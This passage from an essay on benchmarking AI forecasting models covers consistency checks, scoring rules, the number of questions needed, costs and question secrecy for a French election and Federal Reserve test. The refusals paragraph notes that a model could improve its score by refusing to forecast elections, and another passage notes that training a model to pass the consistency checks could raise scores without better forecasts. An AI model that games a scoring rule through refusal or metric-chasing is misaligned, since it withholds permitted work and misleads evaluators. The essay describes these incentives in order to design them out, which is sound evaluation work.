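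These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, many of them the same model with a different prompt. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so almost any measure of ability would show some correlation. Error rates on a general knowledge test, for example, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. The check on conditions had clearly stronger correlations, but it was the best of ten checks, and its lead may be smaller with other models.

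Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording. When the researchers corrected a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Training a model to pass the checks might therefore raise its scores without improving its forecasts.

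In the French test, consistency checks would be most useful as an early warning. If a model's separate answers for the six candidates add up to 130%, the tester knows before the vote that some of them are too high. The scoring plan should specify whether to score these answers as given or scale them down first. The checks are more important for distant events, because no other score is available for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

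### Baselines and scoring

The scoring plan needs at least three baselines:

- **Past frequencies:** for the Federal Reserve, how often it has raised, kept and lowered its rate at past meetings.
- **A simple statistical forecast:** for France, each candidate's chances given the polling average and the size of past polling errors.
- **The market price on 12 April:** the hardest of the three to beat, as the live tournaments show.

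Once the results are official, two people should resolve each question independently from the named source, because with so few questions, one resolution error would matter. The pitfalls paper cites a project in which automated resolution had an error rate of 1–5%.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a candidate with a forecast of 2% wins, the Brier score is 0.96 and the logarithmic score is −3.9. With a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score would be only slightly worse, at 0.998, but the logarithmic score would fall to −6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore also more sensitive to errors in the answer key, because one wrongly resolved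 question can ruin the average of a forecaster who was rightly confident.

The rate question has three possible answers, so it needs its own scoring rule. One option is to average the squared differences between the model's probability for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for the answer that happened and 0 for the others. If a model gives 25% to raising the rate, 70% to keeping it and 5% to lowering it, and the committee keeps it, the score is (0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.0025)/3, or about 0.052.

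The plan also has to cover refusals, which are common for elections. In the original ForecastBench rules, a missing forecast on a market question counted as the crowd's forecast on the due date. Under that rule, a model could improve its score by refusing to discuss the election, because most models do worse than the market price. Counting a refusal as 50% removes this incentive for most questions. The number of refusals should also appear next to the score.

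### How many questions the test needs

Suppose two models answer the same questions and the tester subtracts one model's squared error from the other's on each question. The average of these paired differences is the difference in Brier score. If $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\delta$ is the true difference, the number of independent questions the test needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

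The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good models. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true difference of 0.01,

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 = 42^2 = 1{,}764,$$

or about 1,760 questions. A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic and perhaps a little low. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on BTF-2 implies about 0.19, which would raise the number to about 2,800.

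A test of 50 questions is much too small for this purpose, because it has only an 8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. To count as significant, the measured difference would have to be at least 0.042, about four times the true one, and about one in ten significant results would show the worse model ahead. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 0.06 or more, which is larger than the gap of 0.034 between the best and worst of the four models on BTF-2.

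| Difference to detect | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.03 | 196 |
| 0.06 | 49 |

The 16 questions on France and the Federal Reserve are therefore far too few to rank models. A tester would need about 110 such sets to detect a difference of 0.01 even if all the questions were independent, and the 14 French questions are not, because they all depend on the same voters. A useful collection has to cover many countries and kinds of decision, with forecasts made on different dates.

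A smaller collection can still compare the three versions of the evidence, because the score differences between them may be much larger. ForecastBench's own models improved their Brier score on market questions by about 0.13 when given the market price. Even if the paired differences varied twice as much as in the example above, with a standard deviation of 0.30, about 40 independent questions would be enough to detect that improvement. A tester with a limited budget could therefore find out whether a model relies on polls and prices with far fewer questions than it would take to tell which of two good models is better.

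### What it costs

For its work on past events, FutureSearch paid about $1 a question for an agent that does its own research. At that price, running three versions of 16 questions five times each would cost $240 per model, and doing the same with 1,760 questions would cost $26,400.

Simpler systems are cheaper. Hall's agent covered 675 contracts. Hall estimated that analysing them all twice a day would cost thousands of dollars a month with Claude Opus 4.5 and perhaps hundreds with the smaller Haiku. That is about 40,000 analyses a month, so each would cost between 2 and 25 cents with Opus and at most about 2 cents with Haiku.

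Hall saved money by having Haiku screen all the contracts and sending only the 25 most promising to Opus. This makes sense for trading but would distort a test. The stronger model would answer only questions the weaker models had picked, often because their estimates were far from the market price. In a test, every model has to answer all the questions or a random sample of them.

Karger and colleagues asked human forecasters only 200 of ForecastBench's 1,000 questions, and none about pairs of events, because experts cost more than models. They capped the full set at 1,000 partly so that teams with little money could take part.

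### Public and secret questions

Testers often keep questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Secrecy is less useful for a test about real events, because the training data of a model trained in late 2027 will include the winner of the French election even if it doesn't include the test question. Testers also reveal their questions to a company when they send them to its model.

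| | Public questions | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | Anyone can point out a bad rule, and other teams can take part | Developers cannot prepare for particular questions |
| Main risk before the result | A team could adjust its system to these questions or have people answer them | Nobody outside can check whether the tester chose questions that favour one model |
| After the result | Anyone can check the answers and scores | Checking depends on trust in the tester |
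| Use with later models | Ends when the outcome is in the training data | Ends at the same time for real events, but not for invented cases |

Combining the two makes sense for the French test. The tester can publish a hash of the questions on 2 April, give the questions to participating teams a day before the deadline, as ForecastBench does, and publish everything after 12 April. A few outside reviewers could read the rules in March, after promising not to share them, and would catch most errors like the one about the October meeting.

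Organisers can also publish a test's method and keep producing new questions. ForecastBench's original pool of 6,435 questions allowed about 6.2 million pairs, so a developer who knew how the organisers form pairs would still not know which ones to expect. Long-term secrecy is more useful for invented countries and for rubrics, because no news report will reveal the answers.

### Publishing and retiring the cases

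After the second round, the tester publishes the questions, forecasts, prompts, scores and the record of cuts. Copyright will usually prevent the tester from publishing the news articles, but a list of their addresses, the times they were saved and their hashes lets others check any copies they have. The tester should report every model tested and every question, including the void ones, because lucky results would look like skill if the tester reported only the models that did well.

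The cases then remain useful for a short period as a backtest for models whose training text ends before the vote. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with training text up to June. If that gap of two to three months is typical, new models released from the summer of 2027 on may have the result in their training text. The release date is a safer guide than the stated cutoff to whether a model's training text includes the result.

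Each case should include the date its answer became public. Testers should not use the case to measure forecasting in a model released after that date unless they have good evidence that the model's training data ends before then. Retired cases can still help measure memory if testers compare a later model's scores on them with its scores on equally hard questions about events after its training data ends.
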